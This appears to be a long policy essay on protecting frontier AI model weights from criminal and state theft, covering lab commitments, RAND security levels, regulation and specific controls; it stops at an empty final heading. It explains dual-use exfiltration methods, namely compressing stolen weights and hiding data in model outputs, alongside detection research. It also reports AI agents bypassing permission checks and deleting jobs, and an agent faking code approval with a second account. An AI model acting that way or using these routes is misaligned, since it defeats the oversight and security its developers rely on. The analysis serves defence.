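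ASL-3 is mainly meant to address the danger that a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February describes the people who might do this as individuals or small groups with limited resources. If that is the danger, it makes sense to concentrate on thieves who might make such a weapon or pass the weights to someone who would, rather than on states, which have their own laboratories if they want biological weapons.

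The February report also considers models that automate research, which could "disrupt the balance of power both within and between nations". Anthropic's listed measures against this danger are monitoring what its models can do and checking them for dangerous goals. ASL-3 also protects these models' weights, but not from states, which are the most likely to steal them.

*Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary from Mowshowitz's AI newsletter, describes an unreleased system that Anthropic calls Model 2 and already uses internally. On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 percent, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. If Banerjee is right about what a lagging country would most like to steal, Model 2 is a better target than anything Anthropic sells.

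Anthropic expects securing model weights to become harder for three reasons, according to ai.rud.is. The company keeps adding computing power from different providers, some of which have less mature security than others. AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than companies are improving their defences. And as developers close off distillation and other ways of copying a model, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive.

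The first reason is partly within the company's control, because it chooses where to put its weights. As an invented example, suppose that each site holding a copy has a 1 percent chance of a theft each year, independently of the others. With four sites, the chance of at least one theft is about 4 percent, and with 12 it is about 11 percent. If one of the 12 has a 10 percent chance instead, the chance of at least one theft rises to about 19 percent. A single provider with immature security can therefore add almost as much risk as the other 11 sites together.

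### How Anthropic's promise changed

Anthropic sets out its commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties stronger protections to more dangerous capabilities. The attackers it promised to stop have changed several times:

- **Version 1, September 2023.** Anthropic undertook to make theft unlikely for attackers without state backing. It also undertook that states would not be able to steal the weights "without significant expense".
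- **Version 2, October 2024.** The company covered criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. It excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, along with about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can develop new attacks with zero-days.
- **Version 2.1, March 2025.** For future models that could dramatically speed up AI research, Anthropic promised at least a higher standard, ASL-4, which would protect the weights from states.
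- **Version 2.2, May 2025.** Eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed ASL-3 to exclude sophisticated insiders, such as employees with lasting access to systems that process the weights, and insiders working for a state.
- **Version 3, February 2026.** Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and began publishing its risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals.

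For state attackers, the limit of what Anthropic promised in Version 2 fell almost exactly between opportunistic and targeted attacks. Anthropic promised to withstand a phishing email that an intelligence agency sent to a million people, but not one the agency wrote to a single Anthropic engineer, although the same login protections might well stop both. Attackers outside the scope can still fail, but the company does not promise to stop them.

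The estimate of about ten non-state groups is probably now too low. In 2024, few groups without a state's backing could turn new flaws into a working attack. AI can now search code and write exploits, so many more groups may be able to do this, and the 2024 promise would not have covered any of them.

The timing of the May 2025 change suggests that Anthropic could not have met the earlier standard by the release date. It may also have seen employees who need access to the weights as a separate problem that ASL-3 was never suited to solve. Either way, ASL-3 no longer covers people like Linwei Ding, whom Google trusted with sensitive documents, if their access extends to the systems that process weights.

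There is a reasonable argument for version 3. If a company promises to stop work until it can withstand attacks by states, and that takes years and government help, a competitor with weaker security may take the lead. The drawback is that outsiders have less to hold the company to. Mowshowitz accepts that a developer should be able to loosen a rule when it has good evidence, but he thinks the bar should be much higher, especially when a new model is about to cross a threshold. The August report also changed two of the capability thresholds. Mowshowitz thinks the new one for novel biological weapons is too narrow, because it covers only whether a model can substitute for scarce human experts.

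### What other developers promise

Other developers' policies differ in whether they name an attacker. The terms below come from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025), Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025), xAI's Risk Management Framework (August 2025) and Meta's Frontier AI Framework (February 2025). Companies revise these documents often.

| Developer | What triggers the commitment | Which attackers it covers |
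|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Help for individuals or small groups in making known chemical or biological weapons | Criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies |
| OpenAI | "High" capability, such as giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, or automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | No particular class. The company lists kinds of controls instead |
| Google DeepMind | Serious help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks | Those that RAND's SL2 is meant to stop, mainly lone professionals |
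| Google DeepMind | AI progress that speeds up substantially because of the model | Those that SL3 is meant to stop, including crime syndicates and insiders |
| Google DeepMind | Full automation of AI research at competitive cost | Those that SL4 is meant to stop, including most routine state operations |
| xAI | None. The commitment applies generally | "A motivated non-state actor" |
| Meta | A model that would uniquely enable a catastrophe | No particular class. Meta promises protection as far as it is technically feasible and commercially practicable |

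Google DeepMind ties its security levels most closely to what a thief would want. It asks for more security when a model can do AI research than when it can help with a weapon, which fits the view that states are most interested in research. But SL2 is a low standard for a model that could help with mass killing, because a crime syndicate can probably get past it and could then publish the weights. Google DeepMind also presents the levels as recommendations for the whole industry.

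xAI goes further in one respect, because it said in 2025 that it had already put the necessary security in place. A "motivated non-state actor" could be a teenager or a syndicate with $1 million to spend, so the strength of the claim depends on which of them xAI had in mind. OpenAI's list of controls has the opposite weakness. An auditor could check whether the company has each control, but would have no stated attacker against whom to judge whether the whole list is enough.

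None of the five companies in the table promises to stop a state's top-priority operation, which is what SL5 is for.

### The December 2026 ratings

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes this information to two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not independently verify the report. The many later articles repeat the same story, so they add no evidence.

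Brianna Rosen, who once worked for the White House's National Security Council and has examined both companies' security, was more definite. She told the newspaper that the two were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", which she considers well below what a company needs against China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, saw a mismatch between how the companies describe AI's risks and what they spend on security. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) quotes her as saying that the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

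The difference between "at" and "just below" SL3 matters for defending against criminals as well as states, although most accounts presented the ratings as reassuring about criminals and alarming about states. A company just below SL3 cannot count on stopping a crime syndicate or an insider. The published accounts do not specify which measures were missing. The weakness might concern only insiders, in which case the rating would match Anthropic's own description of its scope, or it might be a route that a well-funded gang could use.

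Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a fair objection to the rating's precision, since an outsider may not know about some of the company's defences, but it does not show that the true level is higher. RAND reasons that a company is about as secure as the weakest route to its weights. A defence that RAND missed would therefore raise the rating only if it protected that route, while a forgotten copy of the weights that RAND missed would lower it. In its August report, Anthropic also agreed with the reviews' main point, that it could not reliably stop a capable state.

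According to Mehta, Rosen told the Financial Times that to improve their security, companies should isolate their systems from outside networks, control their supply chains more tightly and give fewer employees access to sensitive information. Mehta notes that these measures could slow the development of new models. Rosen also thinks the government should share classified threat assessments and expertise with the companies, which would give them some of the secret evidence about state attacks.

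Companies have started to hire people with some of that knowledge. In *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, Constantin (2026) writes that OpenAI has reportedly recruited from the CIA, and quotes the chief executive of the intelligence firm Strider as saying that spies target big technology companies "in the same way" as countries. Former intelligence officers know how agencies work and may recognise an attempt to recruit an engineer. But they no longer see new intelligence about who is being targeted, so hiring them only partly substitutes for what Rosen proposes.

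The ratings also cover only the weights. In the same week, as Faisal recounts, the NSA warned that unpublished discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to the encryption that protects communications and finance. Such a discovery might fit into a few pages, so a company could reach SL4 for its weights and still have the discovery stolen by someone who reads an engineer's email.

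### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

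Signatories must define a security goal, which names the attackers they intend to protect a model against. The goal must include outsiders without state backing, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects, and it must account for what the model can do now and may be able to do later. A March 2025 draft set the minimum at RAND's SL3. The final version doesn't specify a level, so each company can set its own goal within those limits. The final version also exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already free to download.

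The code does not name states, but it is hard to see how a frontier developer could leave them out of the attackers it expects. Anthropic says publicly that it expects attacks from states and cannot yet stop them. The European Commission's AI Office will have to decide whether a company complies if it names an attacker in its goal but cannot stop that attacker, or if it leaves the attacker out for that reason. The same problem arises with insiders, whom the code names but Anthropic covers only in part.

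California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, came into force in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers by "internal or external parties". That phrase covers every attacker but sets no standard of protection against any of them. A developer could say that it protects its weights only from amateurs and still have described how it secures them.

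SB 53 makes the description binding in one sense, because developers must follow the framework they publish and may not make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risks. Violations can cost up to $1 million each. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own practices while giving government bodies the power to check their claims. It reports that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

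| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Non-state outsiders, insiders and others the company expects | "Internal or external parties" |
| Main duty | Set a security goal and put measures in place to meet it | Publish a framework and follow it |
| Deadline for reporting stolen weights | Usually five days after the company learns of a serious breach | 15 days, if the theft results in death or injury |
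| Who receives the report | The EU's AI Office | California's Office of Emergency Services |

The reporting rules differ most for theft by a state. If an intelligence agency copied a model and used it quietly for research, investigators could not trace any injury to the theft. SB 53 would then not require the developer to report the theft as a critical safety incident, even if the developer knew exactly who had done it, but the EU code would require the developer to tell the AI Office. The public might not find out under either set of rules, so the lack of publicly confirmed thefts will remain weak evidence that none have happened. Ziosi and colleagues say that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

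Federal rules were still under discussion in November 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an early outline of a possible law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The outline is based on five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and pacing the frontier as a whole. Weight theft does not appear in the headings for these principles, but the plan depends on weight security. Amodei insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and slowing down at home does less to keep such a state behind if it can steal the leading model.

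An earlier draft bill from Anthropic leaked in October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes it as a variation on the Frontier Act, another federal proposal, with some parts stronger and others weaker. He doubted that it was clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. The effect of such a federal law on weight security would depend on whether it set its own standard or only displaced rules like California's.

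### How far can an outsider check?

A security level is a claim that certain attacks would fail, which is hard to test by attacking. Suppose a company has reached a level if at most one in five operations in the matching category would succeed. To be 95 percent confident of that, a tester would need to see 14 independent operations fail in a row, since 0.8¹⁴ is about 4 percent. At RAND's maximum budgets, those 14 operations would cost $14 million for SL3, $140 million for SL4 and $14 billion for SL5.

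Testers can save a lot of effort by starting with an employee's login or the company's own network diagrams, but they then test only the later defences and have to assume how well the earlier ones work. They also cannot lawfully bribe engineers or break into a supplier, so nobody can fully test the upper levels this way. An outsider who wants to verify SL4 mostly has to inspect the security measures and judge whether they are enough.

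Anthropic's public documents do not allow such an inspection. The August report lists ten controls, and ai.rud.is notes that Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which six. Anthropic has a good reason to redact them, since a published list of weaknesses would help a thief. But readers can tell only that more than half of the controls have limits important enough to conceal, not whether any of those limits would let an attacker reach the weights.

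Anthropic said in an earlier report that its internal Stress-Testing Team and technical staff could read the redacted passages, and that some external reviewers would be able to as well. It said it would ask every reviewer whether the redactions were appropriate. But Anthropic chooses the reviewers. Mowshowitz points out that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, had the authority to request an external review of the August report and had not used it.

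METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed one section of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. The section covered the risk from misaligned models, so the review was not an audit of weight security, but it shows how limited outside access can be. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted their review or prevented its publication. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but an unfavourable review might never have appeared.

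An evaluator with access to the systems can find things that no document would reveal. Earlier in 2026, according to ai.rud.is, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The employee found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic has since fixed some of them. In the autumn, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting evaluators with employee-level access, and he reports that the company has begun working with them. He adds that a White House agreement, the Accord on Super Intelligence, advocated similar steps for the whole industry. Such evaluators could check a security level far better than a reader of reports, if their remit includes security and they are allowed to publish what they find.

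Even a company's own staff may not know how secure it is. ai.rud.is describes an employee at Anthropic who gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The company was not logging that employee's use of AI. The agent started other agents that skipped the permission checks, and Anthropic found out when one of them deleted a large number of jobs. The company believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no record to confirm this. An intruder who quietly read files on the cluster would not have drawn attention in the same way, although he would still have had to get the data out.

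A government agency with access to a company could assess its security using secret knowledge of how states attack, which private evaluators lack. The agency could then publish the company's security level without revealing the weaknesses it found. Companies might hesitate to give an agency that much access, and foreign customers would have to trust its verdict.

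## Do the same defences work against both kinds of attacker?

According to ai.rud.is, the ten controls on model weights in Anthropic's August report include hardware login keys, two-person approval, a list of approved programs and a limit on how fast data can leave. Each of these would hinder both criminal gangs and intelligence agencies. The ten controls do not include networks with no outside connection, hardware audits or rooms that block radio signals, which a company needs mainly against states.

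| Most useful against | Controls | What they take away from the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunists | Fast patching, hardware login keys, removal of exposed secrets | The cheap ways in |
| Both | Few copies of the weights, two-person approval, approved-software lists, limits on outgoing data | The route from a break-in to a stolen model |
| States | Isolated networks, audited hardware, shielding, staff vetting | Routes that depend on equipment, buildings or people |

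The rows correspond roughly to RAND's SL1–SL2, SL3–SL4 and SL4–SL5, though staff vetting starts at SL3.

### Closing the cheap ways in

A patch removes a known flaw, so an attacker whose tools depend on that flaw has to find another. At SL3, RAND recommends installing critical patches within two days on staff devices and within seven on production systems, and cutting off any machine that misses the deadline. The median organisation in Verizon's data took 43 days to patch.

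A hardware login key is a small device that proves its owner's identity by signing a challenge from the website. The signature covers the site's address, so a signature that an engineer gives to a fake login page won't work on the real one. Passwords and texted codes lack this protection.

Attackers can still get around a hardware key. *Passkey-themed social engineering leads to identity and cloud compromise* (Ramakrishnan, Vaghela and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who used passkeys as a pretext to take over accounts and then set up lasting access. A passkey works like a hardware key but can be stored on a phone or laptop. *81 million login attempts hit Microsoft 365 accounts* (Collins, 2026) describes a campaign in which attackers got past the second login step because organisations had misconfigured it.

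Removing exposed secrets means searching code and documents for passwords and keys, revoking any that turn up, and storing the replacements in a system built for them. RAND cites a programmer who scanned every package on PyPI and found 57 working keys to Amazon's cloud. Short-lived credentials also help. Anthropic makes holders of powerful cloud accounts log in again every hour, which limits how long a thief can use a stolen session.

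### States use the cheap ways in too

In January 2024, Microsoft disclosed that a group it calls Midnight Blizzard had broken into its corporate email. ITPro's *Microsoft says Midnight Blizzard hacker group accessed source code and internal systems* links the group to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the agency that Nevo connects with SolarWinds. The group got in by password spraying, or trying a few common passwords on many accounts. One guess worked on an old test account that had no second login step.

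Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Provides Defense Guidance After Nation-State Compromise* describes what the intruders did next, based on Microsoft's account. They found an old test application that still had high-level access to the corporate environment. They created a new user account, used it to approve their own malicious applications, and used the old application to get a role with access to mailboxes.

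In March, Microsoft reported that the group had used information from the stolen emails to reach some source code repositories and internal systems. *Update on Microsoft Actions Following Attack by Nation State Actor Midnight Blizzard* (Dissent, 2024) reproduces the statement, in which Microsoft adds that the group was trying out various secrets it had found. Microsoft had no evidence that the intruders had compromised the customer-facing systems it hosts. ITPro reports that the group's password spraying increased about tenfold between January and February.

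A second login step on the test account would have blocked this way in, and deleting the old application would have blocked the route to the mailboxes. Russian intelligence might still have got into Microsoft, but it would have had to use something more valuable than a guessed password, such as a zero-day.

A more recent case involves Storm-0940, which *A password spray hit 2,250 Microsoft 365 tenants* (Rojas, 2026) describes as a group aligned with the Chinese state. The attack started with one stolen credential in a backup application that thousands of small businesses use. Over four days in October 2026, an AI agent made about 2,900 login attempts a minute against the Microsoft 365 environments of 2,250 organisations.

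Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) classifies this as a compromise of a supplier, ConnectWise, that let the group abuse application credentials. Programs use these credentials to log in without a person, so employees' hardware keys don't protect them. A customer could have secured all its staff logins and still have been exposed through the supplier's software.

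Less selective attackers look for the same weaknesses. A month earlier, *TeamFiltration Targets Microsoft 365 Service Accounts* (Jungco, 2026) reported that hackers were getting into forgotten service accounts that had weak passwords and no second login step. A company that finds and closes such accounts makes both kinds of attack harder.

### Stopping a break-in from becoming a theft

The controls in the table's middle row are designed for an attacker who has already got in. Whether that attacker is a criminal or a spy matters much less at that point, because both have to find the weights, read them and move them out.

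Keeping fewer copies of the weights gives an attacker fewer places to look. At SL3, RAND recommends keeping the weights in a small number of centrally managed locations and stopping researchers from making their own copies. At most 20 people could make a full copy, and each copy would need approval from several people, including a senior executive. Some of RAND's experts thought the number of people with any access to the weights had to fall to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

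Everyone else would use the weights through software that returns only results. Such software is hard to design safely, because even a function that returns a single weight lets an engineer copy the whole model by calling it enough times.

With two-person approval, an attacker needs more than one stolen login or one disloyal employee. If an attacker has a 1 percent chance of controlling each of two approvers, and the two are independent, the chance of controlling both is 0.01 percent. The protection disappears if one attacker holds both accounts. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, described by ai.rud.is, an AI agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used a second account to fake approval for it. At SL4, RAND adds a delay of at least 24 hours before changes to the code that handles the weights take effect, so an attacker who takes over several employees'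 computers overnight cannot propose, approve and apply a change before anyone else has a chance to see it.

An approved-software list stops a computer from running any program not on it, whether a criminal's standard malware or a tool an agency wrote for one victim. A list that allows anything with a certain maker's signature will let a poisoned update from that maker run, but one that allows only exact files, recognised by a fingerprint of their contents, will block the update until someone approves it. RAND expects popular machine-learning platforms to fail a strict review because they depend on so many other packages.

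### How long does a terabyte take to leave?

A limit on outgoing data gives the defender time. The calculation is

time = size of the weights in bits / bits sent per second

Sending one terabyte out over a connection of 10 gigabits a second takes about 13 minutes. At 1 megabit a second, it takes about 93 days.

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, combine this delay with the chance of detection. If the defender has a probability p of noticing the theft on any given day, a thief who needs T days finishes unnoticed with probability

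(1 − p)ᵀ

If defenders have a 1 percent chance each day of noticing and stopping a theft, one that takes 93 days succeeds about 39 percent of the time, while one that takes 13 minutes almost always succeeds. A slow connection therefore helps even a team that rarely notices anything.

The limit is strongest when it is enforced by hardware, for example by a cable that cannot carry more data, because even an intruder who controls every computer inside cannot raise it. For SL4, RAND suggests capping the total data that leaves in a year at about 5 percent of the weights' size. Thiergart and colleagues treat such a cap as the last barrier at SL5, assuming that the weights are much larger than anything that has to leave. The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about the idea. Some considered it extremely useful and cheap, while others thought it ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

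### What undermines the limit

A thief can shrink the weights first. Developers usually need a compressed model to run efficiently, but a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later. Brown and colleagues grouped similar weights together and stored a short code for each group, which reduced a model of 1.5 billion parameters to about 1.15 bits per weight. They then trained the damaged copy on a billion tokens, roughly 0.01 percent of the original training data. Its accuracy on a general knowledge test was 1.6 percent below the original's. Random weights given the same training scored no better than chance, so the repair depended on what the compressed copy had preserved.

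They call this 16-fold compression. The table applies that ratio to a one-terabyte model.

| Limit on outgoing data | Full weights | Compressed 16-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 50 seconds |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 6 days |
| 50 gigabytes a month (RAND's cap for an isolated SL5 network) | 20 months | 5 weeks |
| 5 percent of the full size a year (RAND's suggestion for SL4) | 20 years | 15 months |

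At 1 megabit a second, and again with a 1 percent chance of detection each day, compression raises the thief's chance of finishing unnoticed from 39 to 94 percent. RAND had already advised companies to assume that the useful size of the weights is at most a tenth of the file size.

How well the method works on frontier models is uncertain. Measurements on a model with 70 billion parameters suggested that 160-fold compression might be possible, but they compared the compressed weights with the originals and did not test a repaired model. The method also saves less if the developer has already compressed the model. Going from 4 bits per weight to 1.15 shrinks the file only about 3.5-fold.

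An attacker can avoid the network by carrying the weights out on a drive, since one that holds several terabytes fits in a pocket. At the higher security levels, RAND therefore bans phones and storage devices near the servers, and at SL5 nobody may work on the system alone. However, in the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues would send any transfer above the limit on encrypted physical media, so drives would sometimes leave the building legitimately. Encryption would protect the data on a stolen drive unless the thief also had the key.

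### Hiding the weights in ordinary answers

A model that serves the public has to send out answers, and an intruder who controls its server can hide data in them. At many points in an answer, several next words would sound natural, and the intruder can choose among them according to a code. An accomplice with an ordinary customer account can then decode the text.

In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) propose regenerating a model's output on a second, trusted server. A model picks each token using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Given the same prompt and seed, the trusted server should pick almost exactly the same tokens, apart from small differences in how processors round numbers. An intruder who hides data in the output must sometimes choose other tokens. On a model of 30 billion parameters,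 the check cut the information an intruder could hide to below 0.5 percent of the traffic. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model from a server that sends out about a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

A patient intruder can keep each answer within the normal range of error. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) therefore describes a method that adds up weak evidence over many answers, while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1 percent. In tests on four models, the method caught every simulated attack when the intruder did not know the seed, typically after six to 14 answers. An intruder who knew the seed could deviate only where two tokens were nearly tied, and some of these attacks went unnoticed for all 250 answers in the test.

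The undetected attacks were very slow. One hid about 0.03 bits in each token, so stealing a terabyte would take about 267 trillion tokens. At an assumed $10 per million tokens, an accomplice would have to pay $2.7 billion for them, or about $170 million if the thief first compressed the weights 16-fold. A 256-bit encryption key, however, would fit into about 8,500 tokens. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues accept that their method may slow the theft of weights enough to matter but does not prevent the theft of small secrets.

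If a theft succeeds, a watermark hidden in the weights can help the owner prove where a copy came from. Brown and colleagues found that such watermarks require few resources and are reasonably robust. Watermarks are more useful against a criminal who sells or publishes the model than against a state that runs it in secret.

### Where basic measures fail against a state

Patching does not stop zero-day attacks. RAND gives the example of spyware that infected the iPhones of employees at Kaspersky, a security company. Criminals use zero-days too, but a state with a large stock can switch to another when one stops working.

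Login keys don't stop an employee who is supposed to have access. A foreign government's recruiter can lie about whom he works for, and so recruit someone who would not knowingly help that government. RAND explains that he can invent an identity and a goal to suit the employee's beliefs. For example, an engineer who thinks AI is moving too fast might agree to help what appears to be a campaign to slow it down. Ana Montes, whom Cuba recruited through her opposition to American policy in Central America, spied from inside U.S. intelligence for well over a decade.

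A compromised supplier can also make the customer's own precautions irrelevant. In an attack on Microsoft's Outlook email service, a group called Storm-0558 obtained a cryptographic key that let it forge the tokens people receive after logging in. It used the forged tokens to read accounts at dozens of organisations. Hardware security keys don't prevent this kind of attack because they protect the login, which the forged tokens let the attackers skip.

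### Controls aimed mainly at states

An attacker cannot reach an isolated network over the internet, so he has to get something or someone into the building. States have done this. According to a report that RAND cites, the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme involved breaking into five suppliers and then setting up several front companies to get one mechanic into the Natanz plant with a USB device. Isolation made that attack much more expensive but did not prevent it.

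Hardware audits look for weaknesses that someone built into equipment or added on its way to the customer. RAND wants experts to examine the code embedded in all devices at SL4. In 2024, it named network cards and AI processors as particularly large gaps. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues adds X-rays, electrical tests and checks on a sample of AI chips. A sample may miss a few altered chips. If one chip in 1,000 is altered and the company tests 100 at random, it has about a 10 percent chance of finding one.

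Computers give off faint radio and electrical signals as they work, and a nearby receiver may recover data from these signals. Shielding uses metal enclosures to block the radio signals and filters to remove the electrical signals from power lines. Opportunists have easier methods, so a company that is concerned only about them can do without shielding.

Staff vetting is meant to find people whom someone else could control or has already recruited. In the SL5 draft, it ranges from basic checks for ordinary staff to interviews with those who have the most access and with their references. A basic identity check may be enough to find opportunistic insiders, such as the North Korean IT workers who take remote jobs for the wages, but it is much less likely to expose an agent whom an intelligence agency has trained for years. Colleagues may notice more than a formal check does. RAND cites an American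 defence study of employees convicted of taking data. In almost 40 percent of the cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest.

### Fast updates and poisoned releases

Automatic updates close known flaws quickly, but they also install whatever an attacker publishes under a trusted name, as happened with LiteLLM. A company that follows RAND's two-day patch deadline and approved-software list at SL4 has very little time to review a critical update.

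How long to wait before installing an update depends on what the update is for. Suppose, using invented figures, that attackers are already exploiting a flaw in an internet-facing server, with a 1 percent chance of getting in each day, and that one release in 1,000 is poisoned. Waiting a week adds nearly 7 percentage points to the risk of a break-in through the flaw and removes at most 0.1 points of risk from a poisoned release, so the company should patch at once. If the update only adds features to an internal library, waiting does almost no harm, and the company may as well let others try it first.

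PyPI quarantined the malicious versions of LiteLLM within hours, so waiting even one day before installing a new version would have avoided them. But waiting works only if someone discovers the problem in time. RAND describes malicious code in event-stream, a JavaScript package, that went unnoticed for nearly two months and was included in 8 million downloads. A state that hides its backdoor well can keep it undetected for longer than any practical waiting period. Delays therefore protect better against careless criminals than against a patient state, and they would work less well if everyone waited and nobody was left to discover the problem.

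A company can reduce the conflict by specifying an exact file for each package instead of a version label, because an attacker may be able to redirect the label, as happened with Trivy. It can also try updates first on machines that hold no secrets, where a poisoned package would have nothing valuable to steal. However, malware that waits for a particular target may behave normally during the trial.

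### Isolation slows research

Researchers normally install new packages, copy models and move results around freely. RAND notes that popular tools for debugging models and studying how they work give the user full access to the weights, which its SL3 rules allow only on an isolated machine. Known flaws also stay open longer on an isolated network, because someone has to review each update and bring it in, though fewer attackers can reach those flaws.

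The SL5 draft's requirements may hinder training most. Developers increasingly want to spread a training run over several data centres, which have to exchange huge amounts of data as the weights change. The draft confines each weight enclave to one building and allows no direct network connection between enclaves. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make distributed training infeasible. They speculate that some kinds of training could work with one data exchange a day, carried between buildings on physical media.

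Some research can continue with less data crossing the boundary. The draft suggests summarising results inside the enclave before sending them out, or having the protected model write a plan for an experiment that a less capable model carries out elsewhere. This would be awkward for a researcher who needs the raw results to find out why an experiment failed. Breakdowns would also be harder to deal with, because at SL5 RAND would not let engineers connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix a critical fault in a production system.

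## Which threat should a frontier developer plan for first?

Security specialists disagree about where a frontier developer should begin. Some would start with defences needed only against state attackers, because those defences take years to build and nobody can undo the theft of a leading model. Others would start with patches, logins and other basics, because most intruders exploit common weaknesses. A compromise is to increase protection as models become more dangerous.

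### The case for states first

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo says the United States would still be years away from being able to protect AI systems from hostile states, even if its national security depended on doing so tomorrow. He wants government and industry to spend two to three years developing what SL5 requires, whether or not anyone uses all of it. He calls this "optionality" and argues that having the tools ready does not in itself slow AI down.

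Part of the argument is that some harm is permanent. A company can rebuild a cluster that a ransomware gang has locked, but it cannot recall weights that a foreign agency has copied. Thiergart thinks sabotage could be just as permanent. In *Security*, she describes a "snowball point" at which AI systems do much of the work of improving AI. A developer sabotaged at that point might never catch up, even if it recovered within months.

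Timing also matters, because designing protection in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later. In *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Grunewald and Brass Gershovich warn that companies are spending heavily on data centres that are not on course to withstand attacks by states. Chips have the same problem. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the host computer's processor to isolate their memory, and that chipmakers do not design against physical attacks. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the SL5 Task Force, expects that on the current path AI will probably be automating AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

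These are good reasons to start preparing soon, but they do not show that the next $10 million should go to shielding before patching. IAPS also concedes that foreign attackers often breach even high-security government systems.

### The case for basics first

*This World of Ours* (Mickens, 2014), a humorous column by a researcher then at Microsoft, divides attackers into the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency, and everyone else. Mickens argues that a good password and some caution with email will probably stop everyone else, but that nothing will stop the Mossad, against which he jokingly suggests "magical amulets" or faking one's own death. He complains more seriously that researchers work on exotic attacks while ordinary people still have no easy way to create strong passwords they can remember.

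Alex Stamos, then Facebook's head of security, made a similar complaint at the Black Hat conference in 2017. eWeek reports that he criticised "security nihilism", the view that most threats come from advanced hackers and states, and argued that most harm to internet users comes from simple abuse such as spam and reused passwords. A BBC report of the speech, *Facebook calls for a more people-centric security industry*, quotes him as saying, "We focus too much on complexity, not harm."

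Both men had ordinary users in mind, whom few attackers single out. But practitioners who advise companies gave similar advice after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* (2026), a briefing for heads of security, recommends dividing networks into segments, patching known flaws, controlling logins and filtering outgoing traffic. These measures go beyond patching because attackers may exploit a flaw within hours, before a patch is ready. The briefing also asks whether companies keep an up-to-date list of their few most important systems. For an AI developer, that list would start with every copy of the weights.

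Meserole told Congress that the novelty of frontier AI "does not demand novel security practices", and that many of the important controls are the same as in all cybersecurity. His organisation's members have an interest in that conclusion because they would have to pay for any novel practices, but the Cloud Security Alliance's briefing also supports it.

The basics also have to come first because each of RAND's security levels includes the levels below it. A developer that shielded its buildings but left old accounts open would not be at SL4.

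Mickens's joke that an attacker is either the Mossad or not the Mossad applies less well to an AI company, because a crime syndicate with $1 million and several months to spend falls between the Mossad and a careless spammer. States also have limits, and they use simple methods when those work, as Russian intelligence did when it guessed a password at Microsoft.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, uses the term "security doomers" for people who think protection against states is impossible or not worth the delay. *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* answers them with examples of security that has worked. Governments have generally kept nuclear weapons both safe and ready for use. Companies routinely protect the cryptographic keys that verify websites' identities, even though some would be worth billions to a thief. Brundage's aim is to make stealing a model much more expensive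 than recreating it, which doesn't require making theft impossible.

### Matching protection to the model

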